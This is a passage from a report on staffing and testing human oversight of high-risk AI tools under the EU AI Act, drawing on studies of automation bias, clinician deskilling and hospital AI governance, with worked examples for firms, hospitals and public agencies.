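Gaube and colleagues suggest that explainability and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight, but explanations can also increase blind reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. Participants relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when they also had sources to consult, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

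In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Professionals can have the same trouble. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The images highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have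 revealed the model's bias, but they made no significant difference.

Other experiments show when explanations do reduce reliance on wrong AI answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations helped when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When checking still took a lot of effort, people tended to accept the answer.

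If a recruitment tool attributes a low score to a 14-month gap in employment, the recruiter can open the CV and see that the applicant was on parental leave. If it attributes the score to "limited leadership potential", she has nothing to check, and the phrase may make the score sound more convincing. A language model's explanation of its output may also differ from how it produced that output. Deployers should therefore prefer explanations that point to a particular fact in the file. They should also test whether overseers catch more errors with the explanations than without them, rather than relying on whether overseers say they like them.

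### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs that regular use of AI had weakened Polish doctors' unaided ability to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when examining the bowel with a camera.

Four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

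On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. Compared with the other days in the same period, the AI seemed to add about 3 percentage points, but the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. An employer that wants to know whether a system improves decisions should therefore measure its staff's performance before introducing the system, because it cannot recover that baseline later.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity at the centres. They used it to take more patients from waiting lists, and carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The patients also changed somewhat, although the decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell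 the most, which could partly be because chance had raised their starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, though these were rare.

In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone for the loss of skills. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such loss in medicine only in this study. Replying to published letters, three of the study's researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses.

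### The Norwegian follow-up

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

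| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. Neither group's results after using the AI differed significantly from its results before. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

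The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people work unaided again. The inexperienced doctors also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

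The Polish situation is more relevant to most deployers. A caseworker uses the system nearly every day and then has to manage without it when it fails or when she doubts it, without several months to recover her skills first.

A separate concern is that beginners may never learn a skill if the system does the task for them. The little evidence on this is mildly reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it. The doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working independently, but the study included only six doctors.

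### Keeping skills in use

Less practice at one part of a job is not always harmful. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors with a reliable aid may use their attention better elsewhere, such as in inspecting areas the camera easily misses. They think this becomes unsafe only if the institution does not preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend, but did not test, scheduled work or simulation with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

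Evidence from aviation supports regular practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. Flying by hand is partly a motor skill, so the result may not fully apply to judging benefit claims.

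The extra staff needed for practice are easy to estimate. At the welfare agency with 600 claims a day, a caseworker can review 50 recommendations a day or decide 30 claims by hand. If she works by hand one day in ten, she handles 48 claims a day on average. The agency then needs 12.5 caseworkers on duty instead of 12, and 16 on the payroll instead of 15. With the extra post, it keeps people who can run the service if the system fails. It can also compare their decisions with the system's recommendations for the same claims, which may reveal faults in either.

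One day in ten is only an assumption, and the right amount of practice will differ from job to job. The EDPS recommends testing staff periodically without the system, and an agency could increase practice if the results fall. Where staff make markedly worse decisions without the system, practising on live cases would harm the people those decisions affect, so staff should practise on old cases instead.

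Job rotation maintains a skill only if the other job uses it. An hour at the reception desk may well refresh a tired reviewer, but it won't maintain her knowledge of benefit law. Rotating between reviewing recommendations and handling appeals would do both, because on appeals she would have to work through each case from the beginning and would see which mistakes get past reviewers.

### Technical and legal help

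Some questions are beyond what an overseer can reasonably be trained to answer. A recruiter who sees every score drop one Monday needs someone who can find out whether the provider changed the model over the weekend. If she suspects the tool penalises applicants who mention a disability, she needs a lawyer or an equality officer. The employer should name both contacts, make sure at least the technical one is available while the system is in use, and agree response times with the provider.

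Asking for help should not disadvantage the overseer. While a case is waiting for an answer, it should not count against her daily quota, and the system's recommendation should not take effect. The employer should also share the answers, because the next recruiter will probably have the same question. The adviser can explain how the law or the software works, but the overseer still has to judge the case.

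### Care for people who handle distressing cases

Some overseers work with painful material. A person who checks a system that ranks emergency calls may have to replay a call in which someone died. EU health and safety law already requires employers to protect workers in every aspect of their work, including their mental health. An employer should describe the material honestly before anyone accepts the post, limit how much of it one person handles, and let overseers decline a case without giving a reason. The employer should also offer confidential counselling from someone who does not report to the overseer's manager.

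Cool-down periods give people a break after a hard case, and changing how material is presented can reduce the strain while they work. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishan found that showing images in greyscale eased the emotional effect on content moderators, but blurring them completely made the work difficult. For emergency calls, an overseer could start with a transcript and play the recording only if necessary, though the transcript may leave out slurred speech that the system failed to recognise.

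Employers should be careful with compulsory debriefing after a bad case. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed trials of single debriefing sessions after traumatic events and found no evidence that they prevented the disorder. It recommended ending compulsory debriefing. The trials did not involve people who see distressing material every day, but they are a good reason to offer help without forcing anyone to relive a case.

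## How the arrangement differs between small firms, large companies, hospitals and public bodies

Every deployer of a high-risk AI system has the same duty under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, whatever its size. How well it can carry out that duty depends on the staff, data and money it already has. A large agency can pay for a counsellor and an analyst out of its ordinary budget, but a workshop with 12 employees cannot.

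### Small firms

In a small firm, the same person often uses the AI tool and oversees it. If that person also argued for the purchase, they are responsible for noticing if buying the tool was a mistake.

Small firms usually have enough time for each case. Suppose the firm with 60 employees gets 40 applications for each of its eight vacancies a year. At six minutes each, reading all 320 takes 32 hours a year. The personnel manager can read every application and write her own shortlist before she opens the tool's ranking. Few large employers could do the same. But if she does all that reading, the tool saves her very little time, and the firm might reasonably decide it doesn't need it.

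The firm has too little data to check the tool for bias reliably. Suppose one applicant in ten has a foreign degree, and the tool rejects 60 per cent of them but only 50 per cent of the others. With 32 applicants a year in one group and 288 in the other, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 18 percentage points either way. The firm would need more than three years of applications to distinguish the gap from chance, and by then the provider will probably have changed the software. The manager therefore has to rely on the provider's figures or on other users of the same tool for evidence of bias.

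She also has no colleague who is independent of the managing director. The director can at least put in writing, before the first vacancy, that she may ignore the ranking or switch off the tool without asking. An employment lawyer from outside the firm could reread a few rejected applications each year. If the owner is the overseer, they have enough authority, but nobody can easily contradict them, so the outside lawyer's review matters more.

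Backup is easy. If the manager is ill, a colleague can fill the vacancy without the tool, and reading 40 applications takes four hours.

There is little evidence on how small firms organise oversight. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations and reports that they often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Sharma would rather see a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. A firm of 60 can fit the first four on one page. For organisations short of staff, Sharma recommends listing all AI systems first, then recording why each one is or is not high-risk, then naming overseers for the riskiest. Sharma's company does this kind of work and a dozen clients are not a representative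 sample, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

### What the amended Act relaxes for small firms

The 2026 amendment gives small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) a good deal of relief, and the firm with 60 employees would normally count as one. Most of the relief is for providers. The European Parliament and Council let SMEs use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, as long as the level of protection stays the same. They also let all SMEs set up a quality management system in a simpler way that had been open only to the very smallest firms. These changes help a small software company that sells a ranking tool, but not its customers.

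Deployers get less help. The Commission and the member states must support them, and SMEs in particular, with AI literacy. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, must produce a questionnaire to simplify fundamental rights impact assessments, but ordinary private employers don't have to carry these out. Maximum fines are also lower for SMEs. Under Article 99, as adopted in 2024, an SME's ceiling is the lower of two limits, a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, instead of the higher. For a firm with a turnover of 8 million euros, that means 240,000 euros (3 per cent) instead of 15 million.

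The amendments change Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26, which contains the duty to assign overseers. A small firm can organise oversight in its own way under Article 26(3), and it may need fewer resources because it handles fewer cases. Its size does not lower the competence or authority its overseers must have.

### Large companies

A large company can employ the specialists that a small firm has to bring in from outside. Banks and many other large companies already divide control into three "lines of defence". Operational staff manage the risks in their own work, a risk or compliance department monitors how they do so, and internal auditors check both groups. If a company oversees a hiring tool this way, the recruiters, who want vacancies filled quickly, do not have the final say on whether the tool is fair.

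In this arrangement, people in each line may be less careful because another line exists, a problem known as diffused responsibility. The lines can also be far apart, so a recruiter in Porto who sees a strange ranking may have to convince a local manager, a regional compliance officer and a product owner in Frankfurt before anyone asks the provider about it. A large company should therefore name one owner for each system, require that person to answer every report, and measure how long reports take to reach them.

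In a corporate group, a subsidiary that uses a tool chosen by its parent company to hire its own staff is probably a deployer in its own right, even if the parent controls the settings. If so, the subsidiary's overseer needs the power to stop the tool being used there, even if the parent company objects.

Subsidiaries may also lack their parent's specialists. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that compliance guidance tends to assume access to legal, technical and assurance staff. They think a multinational is more likely to have that access than a smaller bank or a local subsidiary whose parent selects and controls the system. They studied documents about African organisations with business in the EU and did not measure anything, but a Portuguese subsidiary could easily be in the same position. The group can solve this with a written agreement under which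 the parent monitors the tool and the subsidiary keeps the right to suspend it.

Large organisations may not know which AI systems they have to oversee, and they cannot assign an overseer to a system they don't know about. When Sharma asks a room to name every AI system in use, people first list three or four obvious ones, and then someone from human resources mentions a screening tool in a pilot.

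Large companies are also more likely to have works councils or trade unions, which can give overseers some independence. Article 2(11) of the Act allows collective agreements that give workers stronger protection when employers use AI. An agreement could protect overseers from dismissal for overriding the system, as the Platform Work Directive does for overseers at digital labour platforms.

### Hospitals

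Hospitals have staff who are used to making and defending their own judgements. A radiologist, for example, already has the authority to disagree with an AI system. But clinicians have little spare time, and most lack the skills to check how a tool performs over thousands of patients. Hospitals differ widely in whether they can pay someone else to do it.

The best evidence on these differences comes from US hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. According to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, about 65 per cent used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. Of those, 61 per cent had evaluated the models for accuracy and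 44 per cent for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they developed their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system.

Local testing matters because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a university hospital in Michigan. The system missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. The developer had reported considerably better accuracy. A doctor at the bedside could have overridden any single alert but could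 not have known how many patients the system had missed.

A newer round of the survey shows some improvement. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these shares of hospitals that checked all or most of their predictive models:

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
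| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | not asked | 58% |

The 2024 figures rise to 82, 74 and 79 per cent if they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. These higher figures are less useful, because a hospital that has tested only one of its ten models still counts.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 46.7 per cent of hospitals with predictive models carried out all three checks on most or all of them, while 32.6 per cent did none. Relatively few were in between, so hospitals seem either to have a team for this work or to have none. Adoption also differed, with 86 per cent of hospitals in a larger system using predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37 per cent of independent hospitals.

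These findings rely on hospitals' own reports. About half of the hospitals responded, typically through the chief information officer, who may overrate the hospital's testing. In 2024, 21 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had checked it for bias. The survey also shows only a correlation between resources and testing, not that one causes the other. The systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists shortages of money, time and trained staff as barriers to governing AI in hospitals, but warns that the studies it covers do not establish that these shortages cause the other gaps it found. The shortages probably play some part, since testing requires staff.

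Chang and colleagues also asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Hospitals most often named a dedicated committee or task force (66 per cent), followed by heads of department (60 per cent), with IT staff last (41 per cent). In 74 per cent of hospitals more than one body was accountable, and in a quarter there were four. Chang and colleagues see a parallel with the three lines of defence in finance. The parallel may not hold, because they did not ask whether the bodies had different tasks or which had to act first.

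Even well-funded hospitals vary in how they oversee AI. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), Nong describes earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres. Some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, but in others one person basically decided which tools to use. Only four of the 13 mentioned fairness between patient groups as part of the process.

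Since then, the number of tools has grown quickly. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 81 per cent of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and that those with at least one of the 16 listed uses had 9.4 on average. If each use needed four hours of systemic review a month, such a hospital would need about 38 hours a month, or nearly a quarter of a full-time post. The study did not cover testing, so it is unclear whether testing has kept up. American hospitals are also outside the AI Act, and many of these uses, such as drafting notes, would probably not be high-risk in the EU.

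A hospital should leave the oversight of single outputs to the clinicians who use them and make one named clinical lead, supported by a committee, responsible for acting on patterns across outputs. Each tool should be tested on the hospital's own patients before it is introduced. A small hospital that can properly test only two tools a year should introduce no more than two.

Nong thinks poorer hospitals must currently either use AI tools they cannot check or go without AI and any benefit it might bring their patients. She suggests shared technical help, modelled on the regional centres that once helped American hospitals and practices adopt electronic records. Minnesota has started something similar. An abstract by Nong, Schulte and colleagues in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* describes a statewide hub that does research and collects resources on AI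 for very different health organisations.

Another proposal, from *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, is to let poorer clinics keep simpler records and phase in audits, as long as clinicians still review outputs. The paper argues that uniform standards could shut out the clinics that might benefit most. In the EU, a deployer could simplify its internal paperwork this way but would still need competent overseers from the first day.

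### Public bodies

Public bodies usually have to give reasons for their decisions, and people can appeal to a higher office or a court. A public employment agency therefore gets information about its mistakes that a private employer rarely gets, since rejected job applicants seldom complain. The agency should send every successful appeal to the people who monitor the system. Appeals still reveal only some of the errors. If a system wrongly refuses 100 people a month and one in ten appeals, the agency learns of ten errors, perhaps months later, and the people who appeal may be better educated than those who don't.

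The AI Act adds some duties for public authorities. Besides the impact assessment, they must register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database. Article 26(8), as given on the European Commission's page, prohibits them from using a system they find is missing from the database. Someone has to check the database before the agency signs a contract.

Public bodies lack control over their workload. A company can advertise fewer jobs, but a welfare agency has to process every claim, often by a legal deadline and with staff numbers that somebody else fixed a year earlier. If an agency has 12 caseworkers on duty for 600 claims a day, they might have six minutes per claim. If a recession then raises claims by 20 per cent, they have five, and the review gets weaker without anyone having decided to weaken it. The agency should settle in advance how it will respond. For example, caseworkers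 could still give every proposed refusal six minutes and spend less time on approvals, or the agency could borrow staff from another department.

Evidence on whether caseworkers correct a system is mixed. The clerks in Polish job centres hardly ever did, but workers at an American child protection hotline did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow recommendations based on those scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them.

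The hotline workers had information that the tool did not use, especially what the caller had told them. The Polish clerks had little to go on beyond the answers they had just typed into the computer. They also had little time, and their supervisors were worried. Two cases don't prove a general rule, but a public body could reasonably conclude that its caseworkers need a source of information apart from the system, such as a conversation with the claimant.

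Some public bodies are small. A town of 8,000 people that uses AI to assess applications for housing support has the same legal duties as a larger authority but only about as many staff as a small firm. It will probably have to share overseers with neighbouring towns.

### Central or local overseers

An organisation with many sites can put its overseers at each site, at headquarters or at both. Some work is better done centrally. For example, a provider's update reaches every site at once, so 12 hospitals don't need to test it separately.

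Central teams also answer alerts faster with the same number of people. Suppose two sites each have one overseer, and each site gets as many alerts as the control room in the staffing example, where the average wait was 25 minutes. If the two overseers share all the alerts, the average wait falls to about 11 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. This works only if both can deal with alerts from either site. An overseer who has to phone the other hospital to find out which ward a patient is on will lose most of the time saved.

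Central teams can miss problems at a single site. Suppose 12 equally large hospitals use one ranking tool, and the share of foreign-trained nurses it rejects jumps from 20 to 44 per cent at one of them. The group average rises only from 20 to 22 per cent, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. The central dashboard therefore has to show each site separately. Such differences are realistic, as Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that a sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals in one network (*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US*).

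Local staff are more likely to know why something happened. They may remember that the hospital changed its application form in March, while an analyst at headquarters can see only that something happened that month.

It makes sense for the central team to run tests, training and monitoring, and for local overseers to judge individual cases. Someone at each site should be able to suspend the tool there without asking permission, and the central team should be able to suspend it everywhere. If only headquarters can stop the tool, staff who notice an obvious local fault have to wait for people who cannot see the fault. An overseer at one site can also cover for an absent one at another, which costs much less than having a deputy at each site.

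### Overseers from outside

An organisation that cannot find an overseer among its own staff could hire a specialist firm, share a person with similar organisations, or buy oversight as a service from the provider.

The AI Act appears to allow deployers to use overseers who are not their employees. Article 26(2) does not require overseers to be employees, and the amended Article 4 expressly mentions people other than staff who operate AI systems on a deployer's behalf. Under Recital 73, one of the two people who verify a biometric match can also be an outsider. No court has ruled on this, since the duty does not apply yet. Other laws can be stricter, as the German rules on remote driving are.

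Authority is the hard condition to meet. For a consultant to be an overseer and not just an adviser, the contract must state that she may override an output or stop the tool, and the deployer must tell its staff to comply and give her the access rights she needs. Many companies would hesitate to give an outsider that much power, and they are probably better off naming an employee as overseer and using the consultant as support.

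The deployer stays responsible in every case because it still uses the system under its authority. If the outside overseer approves everything unread, the regulator will fine the deployer, which can then try to recover the money under the contract. The overseer will also see personal data, so the deployer normally needs a data processing agreement under Article 28 of the GDPR.

Each kind of outsider has its own conflict of interest:

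- An overseer supplied by the provider has to report faults in her own employer's product. She knows the software well and can get it repaired quickly, so she may be the right person for technical monitoring, but she should not decide whether a fault is serious enough to stop using it.
- A contractor paid per case earns more by checking less. An hourly or fixed fee removes that incentive, although a contractor who wants the contract renewed may still avoid being a nuisance.
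- A consultant who recommended the tool has a reputation to protect, much like the manager who bought it.
- A shared overseer may see the applicants, and perhaps the hiring plans, of competing firms.

A big advantage of sharing an overseer is that firms can pool their data. If 50 firms like the one with 60 employees did this, the overseer would have 16,000 applications a year to analyze instead of one firm's 320. The margin of error on the gap between applicants with foreign degrees and other applicants would fall from 18 points to about 2.5, so a real gap of 10 points would be obvious within the first year. This would work only if the firms used the same version of the tool in roughly the same way.

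Article 4a allows firms to check for bias by ethnic origin or another sensitive characteristic only if no other party receives or gains access to the data. This probably prevents them from sending applicants' records to a shared pool. Each firm could perhaps count rejections by group and share only the totals, but even a total can identify someone if the firm had only three applicants from that group.

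A shared overseer who works 1,600 hours a year for 50 firms can give each firm 32 hours, just enough to read all its applications and do nothing else. In practice, she would monitor the tool and read samples of the applications, while each firm's own manager would still judge individual applicants.

### Two existing models

EU law already lets organisations use outsiders for compliance work in at least two fields. Under Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR, many organisations need a data protection officer, who advises them and monitors whether they follow the rules. A corporate group or several public authorities may share one, and any organisation may hire one under a service contract. Under Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), as adopted in 2017, manufacturers must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who makes sure that they check devices before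 release, keep documents up to date and report incidents. Larger manufacturers must have this person in-house, but micro and small enterprises may use an outsider.

| | Data protection officer | Person responsible for medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use an outsider | Any organisation | Manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover or assets |
| Availability | Easy to reach from every establishment of a group | Permanently and continuously at the manufacturer's disposal |
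| Qualifications | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | A relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience |
| Protection | No instructions, and no dismissal or penalty for doing the job | No disadvantage for doing the job properly |
| Who answers for breaches of the rules | The organisation | The manufacturer |

The AI Act has neither the availability rule nor the protection, so a deployer that hires an outside overseer should write both into the contract. An overseer who reviews monthly figures only needs to be "easy to reach", but if the job is to stop a system within minutes, someone must always be available, which in practice means having a deputy to cover holidays.

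The medical device rule is narrower, and the firm with 60 employees would be too big to use an outsider under it. That makes some sense for a manufacturer, whose faulty product can reach thousands of patients, but an employer with eight vacancies a year has much less need for a full-time specialist. The data protection model suits AI deployers better, since size does not matter under it as long as the person is qualified and reachable.

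Shared AI overseers would probably face the same problems as data protection officers. In January 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, published a report on these officers based on more than 17,000 replies. It found recurring problems, including too few resources, conflicts of interest and a lack of direct access to top management.

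A more basic limit of both models is that the officers check whether an organisation has proper procedures and follows them, but do not decide individual cases. Their work corresponds to compliance oversight and some systemic oversight. Nobody has shown that an outsider who visits once a month can do the work of a recruiter who sees each applicant's file.

A small firm should be careful about making its external data protection officer the overseer of its AI tool as well. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if another task involves determining why and how the organisation processes personal data. Deciding whether to keep using a ranking tool comes close to that. The officer would also have to check whether her own intervention is good enough under the GDPR.

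### One ranking tool in three organisations

The table below compares how three hypothetical organisations might oversee the same applicant-ranking tool. Each would have to adapt its arrangement to the provider's instructions.

| | Firm with 60 employees | Group of 12 hospitals | National employment agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The personnel manager, who also uses the tool | A recruiter for each post and an analyst for the whole group | Caseworkers for single cases and a central unit of analysts and former caseworkers |
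| Authority | She may ignore the ranking or switch the tool off without asking | Recruiters override, the head of personnel at each hospital can suspend the tool there, and the analyst can suspend it everywhere | Caseworkers override, each office can suspend the tool locally, and the central unit can suspend it nationally |
| Review method | She reads every application before she sees the ranking | Recruiters read all low-ranked applications for clinical posts, and the analyst compares the hospitals every month | Caseworkers check each list before it goes to an employer, and the unit rereads 100 random low-ranked cases a week |
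| Backup | A colleague hires without the tool | A recruiter from another hospital | A rota in the unit, and a manual search if the tool is off |
| Main weakness | Too few cases to reveal bias, and nobody independent of the director | Recruiters need ward managers to judge clinical experience, and ward managers have little time | Caseworkers under pressure may accept the lists, and a fault affects the whole country |

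Like the agency, the hospital group would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment if it is public or provides a public service such as health care.

A single fault in a CV-screening tool shows how the arrangements differ. Punzi and colleagues describe how these tools extract information from the CV, convert it into numbers, score it against the job description and produce a shortlist. Suppose that after an update the extraction step no longer recognises some foreign diplomas, so the tool scores their holders as if they had no qualification.

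In the firm, the personnel manager has already read a Ukrainian engineer's application and shortlisted him when she notices that the tool placed him last. She invites him anyway. The applicant loses nothing, but the manager cannot tell from one odd result whether it means anything. If she doesn't report it to the provider, nobody else will benefit from what she noticed.

In the hospital group, recruiters reread nurses' low-ranked applications and put some nurses who trained abroad back into consideration. At the end of the month, the analyst sees that rankings for nurses who trained abroad have dropped at all 12 hospitals since the same Tuesday, which suggests that the cause is the update rather than a problem at one hospital. But nobody rereads low-ranked applications from cleaners and clerks, so by then a month's worth of those applicants have already been rejected.

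Most of the agency's caseworkers don't see the people missing from the list. If the fault affects 5 per cent of low-ranked cases and reviewers recognise it four times out of five, they will find about four faulty cases in the weekly sample of 100. That should be enough for the central unit to investigate within days. By then the agency may have passed over thousands of jobseekers for vacancies that employers have already filled, and it can find those people only if it kept the tool's version number with every ranking.

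## Testing whether oversight works and acting when it does not

The national employment agency would find the fault in its ranking tool only because somebody rereads low-ranked cases every week. Without a check like this, an organisation knows that its overseers are busy but not whether they prevent any harm.

The EDPS calls human oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they describe three standards, each harder to meet than the last. The first requires overseers to take over when the system fails. The second requires them to also notice and correct its errors. The third requires overseers and the system to do better together than either would alone.

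Overseers can also introduce errors by reversing correct outputs. An organisation must therefore compare the errors its overseers correct with those they introduce, giving more weight to serious ones. If caseworkers at a welfare agency correct 10 wrongful refusals in a month and mistakenly approve 15 small payments, the agency may well consider that a success. If they correct 10 small overpayments and wrongly refuse 15 families, the agency would be better off without their overrides.

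### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose two welfare agencies each put 12,000 claims a month through a system, and caseworkers at both override 1 per cent of its recommendations.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 120 | 1,200 |
| Errors the caseworkers correct | 90 | 90 |
| Correct recommendations they wrongly override | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
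| Wrong decisions that remain | 60 | 1,140 |

The first agency has a good system and attentive caseworkers, who catch three out of four errors. Caseworkers at the second catch fewer than one in 13. Auditing every override would not tell the agencies apart, because 90 of the 120 overrides at each agency are right. The difference is in the accepted claims. Of the 11,880 at each agency, 30 are wrong at the first and 1,110 at the second.

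Telling caseworkers to override the algorithm more often is not a remedy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) criticises guidance that treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green argues that people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, so frequent overrides look like quality control without providing it.

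The override rate is still worth recording, because doing so takes very little effort and any sudden change should be explained. If the rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent with no change to the software, the caseworkers may be short of time. Green also recommends tracking overrides to look for racial disparities, which an overall rate would not show.

### Comparing the other measures

A blind second review comes closest to showing whether oversight works. An experienced caseworker decides a sample of finished claims again from the original documents, without seeing the system's recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. A third person settles any disagreement, since the second reviewer can be wrong too. The agency can then count the errors that its overseers corrected, missed and introduced.

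A random sample of 300 accepted claims would contain about one error at the first agency and about 28 at the second. Each agency should add perhaps 60 overridden claims, mixed in so that the reviewer cannot tell them apart. If deciding a claim by hand takes 10 minutes, the 360 claims take 60 hours a month, or 5 per cent of the 1,200 hours caseworkers spend if they give every claim a six-minute review.

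Errors can remain even when a test finds none. An agency that checks 300 accepted claims and finds no errors can be fairly confident only that no more than about 1 per cent of accepted claims are wrong, which could still mean more than 100 errors a month.

The other measures are mostly cheaper, but each leaves out something important:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses | Rough cost for one agency |
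|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case, from the logs | Reviews too fast to be real | Slow but careless reviews | An hour or two a month |
| Blind second review of 360 claims | Errors that overseers missed or introduced | Rare faults, and errors both reviewers make | 60 hours a month, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Seeded errors in a test, 40 cases each | Whether overseers can recognise known kinds of error | How they work on an ordinary day | 60 hours a round for 15 caseworkers, plus preparation |
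| Later outcomes | Whether approvals turned out well | What would have happened to people the agency refused | Little if the data exist, but results can take years |
| Complaints and appeals | Errors that hurt someone enough to object | Errors in people's favour, and people who never complain | A few hours a month to sort them by cause |

Outcomes are a much better test of oversight in some fields than in others. A hospital often learns whether a patient had a bleed. A bank sees which borrowers default but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can have good repayment figures even if it wrongly refused many of them.

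An agency can learn more from complaints if it records what the overseer did in each case. For example, twenty successful appeals would suggest missed errors if caseworkers had accepted the system's recommendations, but a problem with the caseworkers themselves if they had overridden its approvals.

Seeded errors and blind review are most useful together. If caseworkers find planted errors in a test but miss similar ones at work, they know how to do the job, and the agency should look at their workload, targets and authority. If they miss errors in both, they need training or a different post. If they do well at work but poorly in the test, it probably means that the system rarely errs and that they would not notice if it got worse.

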